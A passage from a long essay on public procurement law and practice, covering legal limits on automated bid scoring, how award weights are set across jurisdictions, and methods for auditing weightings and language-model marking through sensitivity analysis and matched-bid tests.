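Companies can still cite the European Court of Justice's *SCHUFA* judgment (2023) in argument. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that banks use when they decide on loans. It argued that the banks took the decisions, but the court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a model whose marks a committee nearly always accepts has in effect decided the marks, even if the committee signs the report. A company can't use Article 22 of the GDPR to enforce that conclusion, but it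 could ask a procurement court to look at the evaluation in the same way.

### Article 30 of Italy's contracts code

Italy extends similar protection to companies. Article 30 of its 2023 public contracts code encourages buyers to automate their work where possible, including with AI, and sets three principles for automated decisions. Firms have a right to know that an automated process concerns them and to receive meaningful information about its logic. A person must be able to check the automated decision and confirm or reject it. The buyer must also take measures to prevent discrimination between firms.

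When a buyer acquires such a system, it must obtain the source code, the documentation and anything else needed to understand how it works. The buyer must also publish a list of the automated tools it uses, so a bus manufacturer could find out before bidding whether the city uses one.

The principles come from disputes over software that Italy's education ministry used to assign teachers to schools, in some cases far from home. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, ruled on these disputes in several 2019 judgments. In judgment 2270, it treated the algorithm as an administrative rule in mathematical form, which people must write and a judge must be able to review in full. The rule had to provide a definite solution for every possible case, because a computer has no discretion.

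Judgment 8472, issued eight months later, was more permissive. The court saw no reason in principle to limit algorithms to decisions where the authority has no discretion, and it set out the three principles now in Article 30. It also rejected commercial secrecy as a reason to withhold the algorithm, because a firm that supplies software for public decisions accepts the transparency those decisions require.

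A price formula easily satisfies both judgments. A language model that marks quality fails the test in judgment 2270, because nobody has written a rule that gives a definite mark to every possible proposal. It might pass the later test if a person can really check the marks. The source code requirement is harder to interpret. The company behind a commercial model will normally not hand over its parameters, and a city that obtained them could not use billions of numbers to explain why a delivery plan earned a 3. The bidder would learn more from the prompt, marking scale, model version and outputs.

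Under a 2025 Italian law on artificial intelligence, public authorities may use AI only to support decisions, and a person remains solely responsible for those decisions.

Before the AI Act's final adoption, the Bristol law professor Sanchez-Graells argued that it would stop member states from imposing the high-risk duties on AI systems that it leaves unregulated. This could affect rules like Italy's. Italy can answer that Article 30 regulates how authorities take decisions, whatever technology they use, and that member states have always been free to require reasons from their own authorities. That answer is strongest for the right to information and weakest for the source code requirement, which comes close to regulating the product.

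### Portugal's new rules

Portugal revised its public contracts code with Decree-Law 177/2026 of 4 September. According to CMS's *Amendment to the Public Contracts Code* (2026), the decree introduces rules on digitalisation and artificial intelligence and applies to procedures that begin on or after 1 October 2026. CMS counts the AI rules among the main changes, but its list of key amendments covers other matters, such as higher thresholds for awarding contracts without an open tender.

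If the revised code keeps Portugal's ban on relative scoring, a buyer will not be able to have a model compare bids in pairs. The model would have to mark each bid separately against a fixed scale.

The decree also lets a buyer set a minimum total score and refuse to award the contract if no bid reaches it. The level of the marks then matters as well as the ranking. With the fixed price scale from 8 to 16 million euros, B leads the bus tender with 64 points. If the minimum is 65, the city buys nothing. If a model gives quality and risk, which together weigh 40 per cent, five marks more each than the committee would, B reaches 66 and wins a contract worth 12 million euros.

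### May a buyer adopt a machine's marks?

The EU procurement directive does not explicitly require a human to mark bids. Buyers have always accepted the results of price formulas, and in electronic auctions software re-ranks the bidders without a committee. A supporter of automated marking could argue that a language model is another evaluation method, and that buyers have discretion over which methods they use.

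The directive excludes intellectual work from electronic auctions, which counts against this argument because it suggests that the legislature did not want automatic methods to rank building designs. The exclusion covers only work that such methods "cannot" rank. Its supporters had arithmetic in mind in 2014, and somebody could now argue that a language model can rank designs. That reading stretches the text, since producing a ranking is not the same as evaluating the design. The exclusion also applies only to auctions, so it is relevant to other tenders only by analogy.

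A prompt is less like a price formula than it seems, because it leaves the model to determine what counts as a convincing delivery plan, and someone has to be answerable for that decision.

A closer comparison is with an outside expert. A committee may ask an engineer to assess the buses' batteries without being expected to repeat the engineer's tests. But the committee can question the engineer, who can be wrong in ways that another engineer would recognise, and it still has to decide what the advice is worth. English law has long limited how far a decision-maker can defer to someone else. In *Lavender* (1970), the housing minister refused a firm permission to extract gravel, under a policy of always refusing while the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal because the housing minister had in effect handed the decision to a colleague. A committee with a policy of accepting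 the model's marks would be in much the same position.

### What a signature adds

A signature identifies a person who has to answer for the decision, which gives that person a reason to check next time even if they checked nothing this time. It does not by itself show that anyone considered the bid. In the Australian case *Pintarich* (2018), a taxpayer relied on a computer-generated letter from the tax office that appeared to waive most of the interest on a debt. The majority of the court found that no decision existed, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one. That finding favoured the tax office, but in a tender the same reasoning would help a losing bidder.

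Paris and Esmail, in *Analysing the potential pitfalls of “AI-judication” in Public Procurement*, see a dilemma when a bidder asks for a review. Running the same software with the same settings makes the review worthless, but if the reviewer uses different software, somebody has to explain why the second program deserves more trust than the first. If people make the final decision, the buyer brings back the human element that the software was supposed to remove. If people defer to the software, the decision rests with a programmer who has no part in the tender.

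A review body does not normally mark the bids again, so the dilemma is less severe than the two Maltese lawyers suggest. It can check the facts, the procedure and the reasons without running any software, as long as the reasons refer to the bid. If B got a low mark because its delivery plan names no backup supplier, a judge can check the plan.

Rama has promised that losing bidders can check Diella's work by hand, which would be enough for prices, certificates and totals. For a written proposal, a record of every step would show which text went into the model and which mark it gave, but not why that mark was right. The commission would have to give that reason itself, based on the proposal.

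A human evaluator can legitimately give the same mark as the model, but must have read the proposal and be able to defend the mark without referring to the model's explanation. This takes up much of the time the software was meant to save. A buyer could save more time by checking only a sample of the marks, but then someone would be signing off the remaining bids without having assessed them.

If a committee adopts an AI's marks without reading them, courts may also be less willing to defer to its decision. Courts usually defer partly because the evaluators are experts, and that reason disappears if nobody on the committee has used their expertise. A losing bidder who could prove this, for instance from records showing that the committee approved forty pages of marks in three minutes, would have a much better case than one who merely disagreed with a score.

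## Who should set the weights?

A committee can defend its marks by pointing to the bids, but not the weights, because somebody chose those before any bid arrived. In the bus tender, the transport department's staff set the weights at 50 per cent for price and 30 per cent for quality, and no passenger, taxpayer or member of parliament had to agree.

### What lawmakers can fix

The best argument for having a legislature set the weights is that a contract affects people whom the buyer has little reason to consider. A city that hires the cheapest cleaning firm saves money, but the cleaners earn low wages, and the tax office loses revenue if the firm pays them off the books. In a resolution on procurement, the European Parliament (2025) cites a finding by the European Labour Authority, an EU agency, that undeclared work becomes more likely when buyers choose on the lowest price alone.

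Price-only awards are common, but estimates differ. According to the Parliament, 20 of the 27 member states awarded more than half of their tenders on price alone in 2023, and ten of those awarded more than 80 per cent that way. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation of the Public Procurement Directives* (2025) reports that 63 per cent of awards between 2017 and 2024 used other criteria besides price, which leaves about 37 per cent on price alone. Both figures can be right if the countries that publish the most tenders also score quality more often.

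The share of awards with several criteria fell from 70 per cent in 2006–2010 to 63 per cent, but the Commission attributes the fall to a changing mix of tenders, so it is weak evidence that buyers have become more focused on price. The Commission also found that buyers in many countries increasingly fail to publish the weight of price, so nobody can tell how many of the 63 per cent gave quality only a token weight.

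The European Commission's September 2026 proposal sets a minimum quality weight of 30 per cent, or 50 per cent for labour-intensive contracts, to reduce price-only awards. Clifford Chance reports that the July draft defined labour-intensive contracts as those where labour makes up at least half of the value. The "comply or explain" exception is broad. Under Article 93 of the July draft, a buyer could go below the minimum if specifications, contract clauses or a combination of these with quality criteria secured the quality, and would only have to indicate which of these applied. This is sensible for printer paper, since a specification can cover everything that matters. But a city that wanted to buy buses on price alone could use the same exception after writing a slightly longer specification.

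The draft also sets the minimum as a share of "total points awarded", which would vary from bid to bid if taken literally. Loyens & Loeff's *From three Directives to one Regulation* describes the adopted rule as a share of the total score, and the only workable reading is a share of the points available. The draft counts the weight of life-cycle costs within that share too, so a buyer could apparently meet part of the quality minimum by scoring fuel and maintenance costs.

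### Thirty per cent on paper

A buyer can meet the minimum without giving quality much influence, as the drone tender showed. For example, the city could give price 70 per cent and quality 30, the minimum, and score nothing else.

| Price formula | Quality marks for A, B and C | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest price over bid price | 50, 90, 80 | 85.0 | **85.3** | 74.0 |
| Linear between lowest and highest bid | 50, 90, 80 | **85.0** | 62.0 | 24.0 |
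| Lowest price over bid price | 85, 90, 88 | **95.5** | 85.3 | 76.4 |

All three versions comply, but B wins only the first, by 0.3 points. In the third, a cautious committee has given every bus a good mark, and B's lead of five quality marks is worth 1.5 points. Against a rival at 10 million euros, B would win only if it cost less than about 220,000 euros more, so the city would be choosing almost on price alone.

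The minimum would still make buyers that now score only price write a quality scale, and a firm with a better product could earn some credit for it. Open Contracting Partnership, in *A digital backbone for EU’s procurement vision* (2026), welcomes the binding minimum as a departure from the lowest price. Clifford Chance expects it to matter mainly in smaller tenders, because large ones usually score quality already.

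Poland and Italy have had similar rules for years, in the form of caps on the weight of price. Poland's 2019 procurement law limits price to 60 per cent for most public bodies, unless the specification sets quality requirements for the main elements of the purchase. Buyers can meet the cap by giving the other 40 per cent to warranty length or delivery time. If every serious bidder offers the longest warranty that earns points, they all get the full 40 and price alone decides between them.

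Italy capped price at 30 per cent in 2017 for all tenders scored on price and quality, but its 2023 contracts code keeps that limit only for labour-intensive ones. An Italian cleaning contract must therefore give quality a weight of at least 70 per cent, compared with 50 per cent in the EU proposal. It is unclear whether the Italian cap could survive the proposed regulation. Clifford Chance points out that a directly applicable regulation leaves no room for extra national rules, and 17 member states would prefer a directive, which would allow such rules. The firm expects the quality minimum to be among the parts of the proposal that change most before adoption.

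The weakness of having a legislature set the weights is that it can't know how much the bids will differ. The same 30 per cent weight applies whether the buses on offer differ greatly or hardly at all.

### South Africa's preference points

South Africa goes further and fixes the price formula along with the weights. Under the Preferential Procurement Policy Framework Act of 2000 and its regulations, price counts for 80 points in contracts worth up to 50 million rand, and preference for 20. Above that value the split is 90 and 10. Bidders earn preference points for specific goals, such as contracting with people who suffered unfair discrimination because of race, gender or disability. For smaller contracts the price points are

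80 × (1 − (P − Pₘᵢₙ) / Pₘᵢₙ)

where P is the bid price and Pₘᵢₙ the lowest one. Each per cent above the lowest price costs a bidder 0.8 points, so a lead of 20 preference points makes up for a price up to 25 per cent higher. In larger contracts, 10 points make up for about 11 per cent. Everyone can calculate the maximum cost of the policy in advance, which no EU minimum or cap allows. The drawback is a jump at the threshold. If the lowest bid is 48 million rand, full preference points are worth 12 million. If it is 52 million and the 90/10 split applies, they are worth 5.8 million.

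Parliament fixed the number of points, but the Act leaves each public body to set its own preference policy within that framework. In 2017 the finance minister issued regulations that let public bodies admit only certain bidders, such as firms with a minimum rating for black economic empowerment. Afribusiness, a business association, challenged them, and in February 2022 the Constitutional Court struck them down. The majority held that the minister had exceeded the power to make rules, because the Act had already left preference policy to the public bodies. The dissenting judges thought the minister had taken nothing away from the public bodies, because the regulations only gave them an option.

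New regulations took effect in January 2023. They keep the 80/20 and 90/10 splits, drop the entry conditions, and let each body choose the goals that earn points. In July 2024 the president signed the Public Procurement Act, which is meant to replace the 2000 Act. It gives the minister an explicit role in prescribing the preference framework, which would resolve the majority's objection. The 2000 Act applies until the president proclaims a date for the new provisions to take effect.

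The case was about who held a power under one statute, not who ought to hold it. A minister can make policy uniform across hundreds of public bodies, while a municipality knows whether any local firm could meet the condition.

### What buyers do with discretion

The individual buyer has the strongest claim to know what a mark is worth. A hilly city needs more powerful buses than a flat one, and a city with an old fleet loses more from a late delivery. The European Parliament accepts this in its resolution and asks that buyers remain free to set priorities according to their needs. It also lists favouritism and unclear criteria among the reasons people distrust public contracts.

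*The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) reports a field experiment with 600 procurement officers in Punjab, Pakistan, who bought everyday goods for government offices. The researchers shifted authority from the officers' monitors to a randomly chosen group of the officers. Those officers paid 9 per cent less for goods of the same quality, and the savings were larger where monitors had tended to delay approvals until the end of the budget year.

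Two Italian studies of public works reached different conclusions about buyer discretion. *The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance* (Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo, 2018) compared contracts just above and below the value under which buyers could more easily choose whom to invite. Discretion made the same firm more likely to win repeatedly, but the observed results were no worse and may have been better. *Discretion and Supplier Selection in Public Procurement* (Baltrunaite, Giorgiantonio and colleagues, 2021) studied a reform that widened discretion for municipal works between 2009 and 2013. More contracts went to politically connected firms, and the winners were less productive. These effects came mostly from the weaker public buyers.

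Palguta and Pertold (2017) found in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* that many Czech buyers set a contract's expected value just low enough to let them preselect bidders. Those contracts went more often to firms with anonymous owners.

These studies mostly concern how buyers choose bidders rather than how they set weights. *Rules, Discretion, and Corruption in Procurement* (Decarolis, Fisman and colleagues, 2020) comes closer to the question of weights. It matched Italian auctions with confidential records of corruption investigations. Letting buyers choose whom to invite was associated with corruption only when they invited fewer firms than the rules required. Auctions that used criteria other than price also carried a higher risk. Officials under investigation chose the risky formats more often, but public bodies that employed such an official used them less, perhaps because colleagues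 limited discretion where they saw a danger of corruption.

Weights are harder to abuse than invitations in one respect, because the buyer has to publish them. But a weight tailored to favour one bidder looks like any other policy choice. A transport department that wanted bidder C to win the bus contract would only need to move 12 points from quality to local content, and it could defend the change as support for European industry.

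Differences in public sector capacity may explain why the findings conflict. *Public Procurement in Law and Practice* (2022), by Bosio, Djankov and colleagues, reports that across 187 countries, stricter limits on buyers' discretion went with better results only where the public sector had little capacity. This is a correlation, and countries differ in many other ways, but it fits the Italian evidence that discretion did most harm in weak agencies. The EU can't assume that all its buyers are strong, since the Commission's evaluation describes gaps in skills, too little training in advanced topics and difficulty in keeping specialists.

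### Experts, and the comfort of numbers

Engineers know how a lower floor or a noisier engine affects bus passengers, and MCDA specialists know how to ask for weights without the usual biases. Neither kind of knowledge determines how many euros a quieter street is worth. Experts also have their own preferences. In the Finnish drone workshop, people who would have valued the best equipment gave price a weight of only 20 per cent.

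Officials may nevertheless present a weighting as expert arithmetic because doing so protects them. Porter, a historian of science, argues in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that public bodies adopt strict quantitative rules mainly under pressure from distrustful outsiders. His main example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and flood defences. The Corps had to defend its projects against hostile interests and rival agencies, and over several decades it increasingly standardised its calculations of costs and benefits. French state engineers also made calculations, but they belonged to a respected elite and could rely on their own judgement because fewer people challenged it. On this account, a numerical rule makes up for weak trust, and its popularity is little evidence that it measures the right things.

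According to Osborne Clarke's *Reform proposals for price as the sole criterion for contract awards* (2025), Spain's transport ministry floated removing subjective criteria from certain road and rail contracts and giving price a weight of 100 per cent, to limit discretion and prevent irregularities. In Spain, criteria that specialists assess are called "value judgements", and those that a formula can score "automatic". The national construction confederation objected that price-only auctions invite recklessly low bids, whereas a full evaluation forces officials to justify each step and leaves a record. Road maintenance firms feared that safer road designs and better drainage would disappear if they earned no points.

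The ministry's plan would move the value judgement from the evaluation committee to the ministry, which would decide for every contract at once what road safety is worth. A price weight of 100 per cent assigns no value to a safer road surface unless the specification requires one. That can be a reasonable sacrifice if the alternative is a bribed committee.

### Opening the weights to the public

The economist Amartya Sen argues that no technical procedure can supply the weights for comparing different parts of human welfare. In *Development as Freedom* (1999) he treats weighting as a matter of social choice, which calls for public discussion and for weights that people can see and criticise. He rejects simply using market prices as the weights. Prices are convenient, but they already contain a valuation that may not suit the question. A bus fare, for example, doesn't reflect what an accessible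 bus means to someone who can't drive.

Sen argues that people often need to agree only on a range of weights, because many weights within it lead to the same ranking. In the bus tender, if the other three criteria keep their proportions, B wins at every price weight from 0 to about 66 per cent. A councillor who wants 40 per cent and one who wants 60 would therefore choose the same bid. Their disagreement would matter only if someone wanted more than about 66 per cent, or wanted to move weight from quality to local content. Because the weights are set before the bids arrive, councillors have to debate them using likely bids, based on market research or earlier tenders.

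The economist Munda (2004) turns a similar idea into a procedure in *Social multi-criteria evaluation*. Analysts study the institutions and groups that a decision affects, use interviews and surveys to find out what those groups want, and translate the answers into criteria. They then assess the options on these criteria and separately record how each group judges the options, which shows who could form a coalition for or against each one. Munda advises against collecting weights from participants and averaging them, because people find weights hard to state, groups with opposed interests rarely converge, and an average gives power to whoever took part.

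The last problem is easy to reproduce. Suppose three people propose weights for the bus tender, listed in the order price, quality, local content and risk.

| Participant | Weights | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Taxpayer | 80 / 10 / 5 / 5 | A |
| Passenger | 30 / 50 / 5 / 15 | B |
| Worker at C's factory | 40 / 20 / 35 / 5 | C |

If the three sets of weights are averaged, B wins by 78.3 points to C's 74.7. If two more factory workers join and propose the same weights as their colleague, C wins by 76.3 to 74.7. The factory has more reason to send people to the meeting than a taxpayer who would save a few euros.

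Munda instead proposes testing a few weightings that represent openly stated ethical positions, such as equal weight for economic, social and environmental effects, to see which options do well across them. He also prefers methods like ELECTRE, in which a low price can't compensate for everything else. These methods suit a decision about where to build a road better than a tender, because they can leave the buyer without a winner, as happened with the buses.

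Public scrutiny also takes time and effort, so public bodies are unlikely to hold hearings on routine purchases such as photocopiers. But a city that buys buses every few years could ask wheelchair users, drivers and residents what they care about long before it writes the tender.

### Weights learned from past awards

Software could also set the weights. If a city has records of earlier tenders, with each bid's marks and the winner, a program can search for the weights that best explain the choices. A common model is

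probability that b wins = exp(T(b)/s) / (exp(T(1)/s) + … + exp(T(k)/s))

Here k is the number of bids, T is the weighted total and s measures how erratic the choices were. The program searches for the weights that make the actual awards most probable.

In 1970 the psychologist Goldberg modelled how 29 clinicians judged from test scores whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The models were generally more accurate than the clinicians because they applied each clinician's weights more consistently than the clinician did. This gives some support for taking tender weights from a model of a procurement committee's past judgements, which might likewise be more consistent than the committee.

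Goldberg could check the answers against the patients' diagnoses. A tender has no correct answer to check against, so a learned model can only repeat what the buyer did, including the buyer's mistakes. In the drone tender, the scales gave price far more influence than the workshop participants later said they wanted. A model trained on awards like that one would reproduce this accidental weighting as if the buyer had intended it. In a country that awards four fifths of its tenders on price alone, the model would give quality almost no weight. If connected firms won under lax rules, its weights would favour whatever those firms were good at. Brojka's warning about training Diella on Albania's past awards therefore applies to weights as much as to marks.

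Past awards also contain less information than they seem to. B's win in the bus tender is consistent with a wide range of price weights. If every earlier bidder had the same local content, the program will still produce a number for it, even though the record can't show what the city would pay for more.

Training on results would be better than training on awards. The July draft would bring data on whole contracts into national collections, and Open Contracting Partnership notes that this would include contracts from 10,000 euros upwards. With such data, a program could estimate how much a higher risk mark reduces delays. But it would have results only for firms that won, and even a perfect forecast of delays wouldn't measure how much a day's delay matters to passengers.

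Letting the supplier of a general language model set the weights is no better justified than taking them from past practice. The weights such a model gives to award criteria come from training for other purposes. A supplier that sold one system to a hundred cities would in effect decide how all of them trade off price against other criteria, and voters in those cities could not vote the supplier out. Software is more useful for showing people what their own weights imply, since it can recalculate the winner for thousands of weightings in a second.

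### Dividing the decision

Most legal systems already split the task, and they differ in what they leave to the buyer.

| Arrangement | What the law fixes | What the buyer chooses | Price premium that non-price points can justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU directive of 2014 | Publication of the weights | Weights, formula and scales | No fixed limit |
| EU proposal of 2026 | At least 30 or 50 per cent for quality | Criteria, formula and scales | No fixed limit |
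| Poland | At most 60 per cent for price | Criteria, formula and scales | No fixed limit |
| Italy, labour-intensive contracts | At most 30 per cent for price | Criteria, formula and scales | No fixed limit |
| South Africa | 80/20 or 90/10, and the price formula | The goals that earn preference points | 25 or 11 per cent |

The EU has also tried setting a money value for emissions directly. Its 2009 directive on clean vehicles gave buyers a method that valued carbon dioxide at 3 to 4 cents a kilogram and assumed a bus would run 800,000 kilometres. A bus that emitted 300 grams less per kilometre would save 240 tonnes over its life, worth 7,200 to 9,600 euros. Buyers could use up to twice the standard values. Few buyers used the method, and a 2019 revision replaced it with minimum shares of clean vehicles in public purchases.

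The sums were small compared with the price of a bus and tedious to calculate, but it made sense to divide the decisions between the legislature and the city. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever the bus runs, so a city has no special knowledge of how to value that harm and a strong incentive to ignore it. The same is true of dependence on a single foreign supplier. Comfort and punctuality affect the city's own passengers, and the city knows more about these than any legislature does.

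On that basis, lawmakers would set money values for effects that reach beyond the buyer. Engineers would define what a quality mark of 50 or 90 means, after hearing from passengers and drivers. The elected council would decide, before the tender, how much the city will pay for each extra mark, and councillors would have to answer for that figure. They could still set it to help a local factory, but only in public and without knowing the bids.

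Nobody has tested this division against the usual practice, and it would be hard for a small town to apply. Given the evidence that limits on discretion help weak buyers most, the law could supply default scales, a default formula and a default value per mark for common purchases such as cleaning or school meals. A buyer with the staff to do better could depart from them if it published its reasons. This would be a more demanding form of "comply or explain" than the Commission's, because a buyer that followed the defaults would know what its weights were worth in money.

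## How can a weighting be audited?

Once a council has decided how much a quality mark is worth, it must check whether the scoring follows that decision. If the scoring uses weights and a price formula, anyone with a spreadsheet can do most of the checking in an afternoon. Auditing a language model that proposes marks takes longer, because its trade-offs between criteria aren't written down and the auditor has to infer them from its marks.

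### Before the deadline

EU law does not require the city to publish its price formula and marking scales, but if it publishes them with the weights, every bidder can check the arithmetic later. The city can also publish what the weights are worth in money. Under its lowest-price formula, it has to assume a lowest bid to do this, because the value of a mark depends on that bid and nobody knows it yet. For a bus contract priced at 12 million euros, ten quality marks are worth 0.96 million if the lowest bid is 9 million, 0.86 million if it is 10 million and 0.79 million if it is 11 million. Ten marks for local content or risk are worth a third as much. If the city instead subtracted a fixed sum per mark from each price, it could publish a single number. Either way, the tender documents should state who approved the amounts and when.

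Staff can then try the rule on plausible bids. Suppose they expect three bids much like A, B and C, and let each price stay the same or move a million euros up or down, which gives 27 combinations. The bid like B wins all 27 under the lowest-price formula, although it leads by only 0.6 points in three of them. Under the linear formula, the bid like A wins 21 and the bid like B wins 6. The city can therefore see, before it commits to a formula, that the choice is largely between cheaper and better buses. Staff can also vary the quality marks. If they expected a mark of 80 for B instead of 90, B would still win 22 of the 27 under the lowest-price formula.

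An official who wanted to help a particular firm could use the same exercise to find the formula that favours it. The city should therefore record every formula and weighting that staff tried, and show the full record to whoever gives the approval.

### After the bids arrive

By now the city can no longer change its weights, but it can find out how much the award depended on them. For each losing bid, the auditor calculates how much weight would have to move from one criterion to another before that bid caught up:

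weight to move = 100 × lead / (gap on the criterion that loses weight − gap on the criterion that gains it)

The winner, B, leads C by 6.95 points. B's mark is 30 higher than C's on risk and 50 lower on local content, so each percentage point of weight moved from risk to local content cuts B's lead by 0.8 points. The two bids would tie after a shift of 6.95/0.8, or about 8.7 percentage points.

| Weight moves from | To | Percentage points needed | New winner |
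|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Local content | 8.7 | C |
| Price | Local content | 11.2 | C |
| Quality | Local content | 11.6 | C |
| Quality | Price | 13.5 | A |

No other shift of weight between two criteria changes the result. No rule determines whether 8.7 points is a lot, but the two official guides that convert identical counts into percentages differ by up to 10 points on a single criterion, so using a different guide could move a weight by that much. Most disagreements among staff about the weights seem unlikely to change the award, but a colleague who wants more weight on local production might change it.

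The same method works for marks. B would lose the contract if its quality mark fell by more than 23, which is a little over one level on the 0 to 5 scale. C would win if B's quality and risk marks were each one level lower. An auditor with limited time should therefore read the reasons for those two marks first.

To test for rank reversal, the auditor removes each losing bid in turn and recalculates. B still wins when either A or C is removed. Adding bids is a harder test. The city's formula passes because the shift price for A and B, 19.2 million euros, is far above the lowest bid, and C costs more than B and scores lower on the other criteria combined. The linear formula fails because a poor fourth bid at 17 million euros would lose but still move the contract from A to B. According to Schotanus and colleagues, buyers often say that reversal is unlikely in the tender at hand. These calculations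 show whether the buyers are right.

Finally, somebody who took no part in the evaluation recalculates the totals, ideally before the city tells the bidders the result. That person should start from the bids and the evaluators' signed mark sheets, because the committee's spreadsheet may contain typing errors. A neighbouring city could do this in exchange for the same service.

### The one-page record

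For the bus tender, the checks would produce a record like this one. The dates and the approving body are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scoring rule | Price 50, quality 30, local content 10, risk 10; price mark = 100 × lowest price / bid price |
| Approved by | City council, 3 March; bids opened 20 May |
| Value of ten marks at a price of 12 million euros | Quality 0.79 to 0.96 million; local content and risk 0.26 to 0.32 million each |
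| Simulation | Bid like B wins 27 of 27 price combinations |
| Alternatives tried | Linear formula: bid like A wins 21 of 27 |
| Result | B 80.7, C 73.7, A 73.0 |
| Smallest shift in weight that changes the winner | 8.7 points from risk to local content |
| Smallest fall in B's quality mark that changes the winner | Just over 23 marks |
| Rank reversal | None from removing A or C; none possible from adding a losing bid |
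| Independent recalculation | Same totals |
| Language model | None used |

A losing bidder could read this in a few minutes and see whether it has grounds to complain. A's manager would learn that the city was willing to pay nearly a million euros for ten quality marks, which is more useful for the next tender than a letter praising B's seats.

### The same check on driving software

Engineers who train self-driving cars also turn unlike things into points. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, and its designers write a reward function that sets how many points it gains for arriving and loses for crashing. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes eight quick checks of reward functions, one of which converts the points into a number that people can judge.

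The check compares three trips, in which the car arrives, stays parked, or crashes halfway. It finds the probability p of arriving at which the points make driving and staying parked equally good:

reward for parking = p × reward for arriving + (1 − p) × reward for crashing

Suppose the car gets 100 points for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. Driving then scores higher on average than staying parked as long as the car crashes on fewer than two trips out of three. For a 10-kilometre trip, that limit is one crash for every 10 kilometres driven. Few designers would choose such a rate deliberately, but −50 doesn't look absurd until someone converts it into a crash rate.

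Knox and colleagues were able to apply the check to nine published reward functions, including one from a racing game. Seven gave more points for crashing halfway through a trip than for staying parked. Even the strictest of the nine would have allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes as the researchers estimated for a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17.

Euros per quality mark show the trade-off in a tender's weighting, as kilometres per crash do for a car. Knox and colleagues also suggest money as the unit of reward. Engineers can compare the car's figure with accident statistics, but no statistic gives the right price of a more comfortable bus. The check can only show the exchange rate, and the council still has to judge whether it is right.

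Another of their checks is easy to apply to tenders. The designer picks two outcomes that everybody ranks the same way and sees whether the points rank them that way too. The city could have compared B with the invented fourth bid, which had a quality mark of 36 but full marks for local content and risk. If all the staff preferred B, they would have seen from the fourth bid's total of 80.8, before the tender, that they needed a minimum quality mark.

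Knox and colleagues also warn against adjusting the points until the result looks right. All eight research teams that described their process had done so. A buyer that changes its weights until the expected supplier wins the simulation makes the same mistake, perhaps without bad intent.

### Freezing the model

If a language model proposes the quality marks, the audit has to cover its exact configuration. *MAWILE* (2026), a system for inspecting models that judge text, divides this into the model and its settings, the prompt, the marking scale, the set of possible marks, and the code that extracts a mark from the model's answer. Changing any of these could change a mark, so the city should record the version of each before the deadline and use only those versions.

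The city can freeze the model itself most easily if it holds a copy. The British funder installed open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, for Thelwall and colleagues, and could run the same ones years later. If a commercial model runs on the supplier's servers, the city depends on the supplier to keep the old version available, and should ask for that in its contract.

The log should allow another person to repeat each mark. *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (2026), a method for testing models on financial documents, offers a usable list of what to record: the input documents, the prompt, the model version, the raw output, each score with a one-sentence justification, the total and the time. It also cuts every document to about 6,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. A tender system with such a limit could drop the last chapters of a long bid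 without anyone noticing, so the log must contain both the file the bidder sent and the text the model received.

The next step is to score the same bid repeatedly, because an auditor can't recognise a bias without knowing how much the marks vary by chance. *MAWILE* runs each item several times to set a baseline before changing anything. Chance variation differs widely. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 172,800 combinations of freelancer and project three times each, and its score varied in only 2.5 per cent of them. Suppose the city's model is noisier, with a standard deviation of 5 marks for one bid. After ten runs on each of two versions of the bid, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 2.2 marks, so a gap of 4 could easily be chance. After 40 runs on each, the standard error is 1.1, and a gap of 4 almost certainly isn't chance.

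### Matched bids

The most informative test uses pairs of bids that differ in one feature. The city takes an invented bid, adds two pages of fluent text containing no new commitments, and has the model mark both versions.

Suppose the extra text raises the quality mark by 4. Quality has a weight of 30 per cent, so the padded bid gains 1.2 points. At B's price, where a million euros is worth 3.47 points, that equals about 0.35 million euros. The city's scoring would therefore reward length, which is not a published criterion. B's lead in the bus tender is large enough that it would still win. But with weights of 70 for price and 30 for quality, B beat A by only 0.3 points, so two pages of padding in A's bid would have won A the contract.

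Models differ in whether they favour padded answers, so a buyer has to test the one it will use. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that three of the five models it tested preferred the padded answer by 0.24 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 means no preference. Claude leaned slightly the other way, at −0.12, and GPT-4o was close to neutral.

The pair must differ only in the feature under test, which is hard to ensure. For some tests, *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) left the answer unchanged and attached a note, such as one that lent it prestige. Changing length or tone meant editing the prose, so six graduate students compared 500 edited answers with the originals to check that the edits had not lowered the quality. A bus buyer could ask two engineers to confirm that the padded bid offers nothing more than the plain one.

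A model that ignores padding could also be ignoring everything else, so the opposite test puts a real defect into a bid and checks whether the model detects it. *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (2026) did this with grant proposals, damaging each on one of six aspects of quality, and counted a defect as detected only if the review criticised it or its consequence. The city could delete the backup supplier from a delivery plan, and an unchanged mark would mean that the model isn't marking the plan.

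The city should decide in advance how much an irrelevant change may move a score, for example by one quality mark, which is worth about 86,000 euros at B's price. It has to run these tests on invented or old bids before the deadline, because it must normally fix its method before it opens the real ones. If the model fails, staff can rewrite the prompt or set a page limit, then rerun all the tests. If a problem appears only with the real bids, such as a mark that changes when the firm's name is removed, it's too late to repair the prompt, so the committee should mark that criterion itself.

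### Recovering the weights a model uses

Pairs test one feature at a time. To find out how the model weighs several features, the auditor varies all of them independently and fits a regression:

mark = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ + error

Each x is 1 if a bid has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and each b is the number of marks that the feature adds. Suppose a model scores four versions of one bid, with and without padding and with and without a second battery supplier. It gives the plain version 70, the padded one 74, the one with the second supplier 76 and the one with both 80. Padding then adds 4 marks and the second supplier 6, which are worth about 0.35 million and 0.52 million euros at B's price. An engineer would immediately see a problem with a scale that gives padding two thirds as many marks as a second supplier.

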